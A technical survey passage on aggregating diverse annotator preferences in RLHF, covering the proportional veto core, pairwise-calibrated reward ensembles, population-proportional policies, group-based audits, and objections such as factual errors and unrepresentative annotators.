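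Micha and Kizilkaya extend the veto to whole rankings. In the simpler of their two versions, the response in position r must satisfy |N_a(T)| ≥ (m − r + 1)|T|/n for every group T. One way to find such a ranking is to have everyone vote steadily against their least favourite remaining response. A response drops out after receiving n votes, and the last to drop out ranks first. In the example, E drops out first, then A, then D, while B and C tie. The table compares this test with the axioms, each applied alone, on this profile and on the earlier profile of five annotators and four responses.

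| Requirement | Rankings left, 60/40 with five responses | Rankings left, earlier ABCD profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24 |
| Pareto efficiency | 120 | 12 |
| Condorcet consistency | 24 | 6 |
| Pairwise majority consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional veto for rankings | 2 | 6 |

When two blocs oppose each other, the veto excludes far more rankings than Pareto efficiency does. On the ABCD profile, the veto only requires D to be ranked last, which is compatible with Condorcet consistency. In the 60/40 case, no ranking satisfies both the veto and Condorcet consistency.

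Michael Dummett's proportionality for solid coalitions, which protects people's top choices, can favor responses that the veto test ranks low. If we apply it to the first two places, then the first three, and so on, A must be in the top two and E in the top three, whereas the veto test puts A fourth and E last. Micha and Kizilkaya explain the relationship by proving that their stronger veto test is equivalent to a version of Dummett's condition with everyone's preferences and the final ranking reversed. Dummett's condition makes sense if users will see several top responses, and the veto test makes sense if they will see one.

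The veto depends on the number of responses, which is a weakness here because, as Halpern and colleagues warn, language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. If we add two paraphrases of A, which the larger group ranks just below A and the smaller group ranks just above it, the 40% can veto only two of the three versions of A, while the 60% can veto B, C, D and E. The core then contains only a paraphrase of A. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) replaces the count with a probability distribution over responses, but someone still has to choose that distribution.

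The other weakness is that win rates don't determine the core. Two populations in an earlier example had win rates of 50% on every pair, although one was split between ABC and CBA and the other between BAC and CAB. Each half can veto its last choice, so only B survives in the first population and only A in the second. Any method that uses win rates alone must choose an option outside the core in at least one of them. An auditor therefore needs several judgements from the same person about the same prompt.

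The compromise can also lower average welfare. If the five responses are evenly spaced on a line and each group is located at its favourite, choosing B instead of A raises annotators' average distance from the chosen response by 12.5%. If B, C and D are all close to E, the increase is almost 50%. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of rules between the proportional veto and a version that gives majorities more power, so a developer could choose how strongly to protect minorities.

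### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* gives up the single reward and learns a weighted set of them, called an ensemble. For each pair of responses, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and let p̂ be the total weight of the rewards that rank a above b. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. In the 60/40 case, a reward that always follows the 60% has an error of 0.16. Two rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have none. A single reward that shares the prompts 60/40 has an error of 0.24, so this test penalises the kind of sharing that we considered at the start.

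Perfect calibration is strictly more demanding than Pareto efficiency, because it requires every reward in the ensemble to follow every unanimous preference and also requires the rewards to split on every other pair in the same proportions as the annotators. A single reward can be perfectly calibrated only if the annotators agree on every pair.

With one prompt and m responses, some ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards is perfectly calibrated, but the paper proves that finding one is NP-hard even when we know every win rate. Approximate calibration takes a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε, regardless of population size, because if we draw k annotators at random and weight their rewards equally, the expected squared error on a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 rewards therefore achieves ε = 0.01.

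Another theorem limits the total weight of outliers, defined as rewards that disagree with a random annotator more than c times as often as the best reward does, plus a margin of (c + 1)√ε. For c of at least 2, this weight is at most 1/(c − 1), and removing the outliers leaves a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))². The paper presents this as protection against extreme views, but the definition doesn't distinguish extreme views from unpopular ones. If a 10% group disagrees with everyone else on every prompt, its reward disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. When ε is zero, the group's reward is an outlier for any c below 9, and removing it leaves the group unrepresented while adding only 0.01 to the calibration error.

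Developers don't need to know who the annotators are, and one label per pair is enough to find the better of two ensembles, given enough pairs. With n labels on each pair, the measured error exceeds the true error by the average of p*(1 − p*)/n, which is the same for every ensemble. To learn how well calibrated an ensemble is, developers need at least two labels per pair, so that they can estimate this excess from how often the two labels disagree.

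The training algorithm adds one reward at a time, fitting each to the ensemble's remaining error and then adjusting all the weights. The researchers trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on new prompts. Ensembles of two to four rewards had lower error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six rewards.

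That comparison is less impressive than it sounds on some of the datasets. Two exactly opposite rewards with equal weights always give p̂ = ½, without using any information about the annotators' preferences. If p is the share of annotators who choose the more popular response, the best single reward has an error of (1 − p)² and the opposite pair has an error of (p − ½)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − p, so the opposite pair has the lower average error when the average majority share is below 0.75.

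| Dataset | Average majority share | Best single reward's error minus the opposite pair's |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM (labels from reward models) | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | −0.09 |

An ensemble's success on the Reddit summaries is better evidence than its success on MultiPref, because only on MultiPref could it beat any single reward without learning anything. The average majority share on MultiPref is also oddly low, since four people tossing coins would produce an average of 69%. The handling of ties may explain this.

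Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee that any reward in the ensemble represents an actual group. Suppose that, for two prompts from the 60/40 case, 20% of the ensemble's weight is on rewards that agree with the larger group on both prompts, 40% is on rewards that agree with it only on the first, and 40% is on rewards that agree with it only on the second. The ensemble is calibrated, but none of its rewards agrees with the smaller group on both prompts. The paper accepts this limitation and aims only to find some ensemble that fits the win rates.

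### Probabilities in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply proportionality directly to the language model's policy. Let w(a) be the share of people whose favourite response is a. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires

π(a) / w(a) ≥ α for every response a that is somebody's favourite,

where α is positive and may depend on the profile. Always following the 60% gives the smaller group's favourite no probability, so it fails for every α. Picking a person at random and giving their favourite achieves α = 1, but win rates don't reveal how many people have each favourite.

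Win rates do put an upper limit on each group's size. Anyone whose favourite is a prefers it to every rival, so w(a) can't exceed u(a), the lowest win rate of a against any other response. Kim and colleagues set π(a) = u(a)/Σu, which guarantees that α is at least 1/Σu. With two responses, this gives exactly 60/40. With the five responses from the veto example, u is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for each of the others, so A gets 27% and B, C, D and E get 18% each. More than half of the probability goes to responses that are nobody's favourite. If the two groups ranked 100 responses in opposite orders, their favourites would get about 1.5% and 1%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on win rates can guarantee an α above 2/m on every profile of m responses.

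They also prove that their axiom is incompatible with a version of Condorcet consistency that requires the policy to give the Condorcet winner all the probability. The version for rewards requires only that the winner have the highest reward. A reward equal to u satisfies it, because a Condorcet winner has u above one half and every other response has u below it. The conflict arises when training makes the policy always choose the response with the highest reward.

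The table shows Kim and colleagues' results without the parameter they add to make their policy gradually more deterministic. For films, the standard method is RLHF, and the win rate is against a random choice. For the other tasks, the standard method is direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the win rate is against the original language model.

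| Task | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: α | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, ranked by 1,297 people | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours, simulated people | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise, labels from GPT-4.1 | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style, labels from GPT-4.1 | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

Nash learning from human feedback also scored zero on films, where the theory guaranteed an α of only 0.26, so the method did better than its worst case. The language model results are weaker evidence because the two methods were almost equally proportional on expertise, and because GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the model's answers.

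Proportional methods also limit how much influence a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under Kim and colleagues' method, a group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2. A 10% group could still reach 55% in the worst case, although the usual figure should be much lower.

### Audits that use group labels

If we know which group each annotator belongs to, we can measure how well a model serves each group. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a method for training on feedback from several groups, does this for eight countries on a set of opinion questions. Its training raised the worst-served country's alignment score from 0.66–0.72 to 0.81–0.84, depending on the model. A fairness index across countries was already about 0.94 before training. Such an index isn't enough on its own because it can be high when a model serves every group equally badly.

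These scores also give every group equal weight, whatever its size. In the 60/40 case, a model that took each side half the time would serve both groups equally but give the smaller group more than its proportional share. The scores also depend on how the auditor defines the groups, since a group that looks well served on average may contain people whose side the model never takes.

### Should a model mirror every disagreement?

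If the 40% are mistaken about a fact, a calibrated ensemble that samples one reward per request would give a false answer 40% of the time. Majority rule does much better if errors are independent, because the majority of 25 annotators would then be right 85% of the time. If the majority is wrong, sampling at least produces some correct answers, but this is a poor reason to give up on finding the truth.

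*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators that help determine when proportionality is appropriate. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgements, worries about representation are misplaced. If they provide evidence, for example about which responses cause harm, the developer needs diverse annotators, but not in proportional numbers. If they have authority to decide how the model should behave, representation directly affects fairness. A 60/40 split could arise in any of these cases, so a developer can't tell from the labels which one applies.

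A defender of proportionality could first remove false or unreasonable responses and then represent people's views about the rest. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar idea, Overton pluralism, in which a model presents a range of reasonable responses. Removing false responses first answers the objection about facts, but whoever decides what is reasonable has much of the power that proportionality was supposed to share. The pairwise-calibration paper recommends a neutral answer or a refusal on some highly contested questions, and warns that apparently neutral answers can have hidden biases.

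Another objection is that sampling serves individual users badly. If users resemble the annotators, a random 60/40 choice matches a user's own side 52% of the time, versus 60% for majority rule. Letting each user choose a reward from the ensemble would match everyone's side, which is better than sampling or majority rule when an answer affects only the person who asked. But it could reinforce people's biases, and it doesn't help when a model has to produce one answer for everybody, such as a public summary of a political dispute.

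Finally, annotators may not resemble the people a model affects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more educated people, and that the models reflected the opinions of older and religious adults less well. An ensemble calibrated to a skewed group of annotators would reproduce the skew. A developer could correct for this by recruiting or reweighting annotators, but would need to record who they are, which pairwise calibration was meant to make unnecessary.
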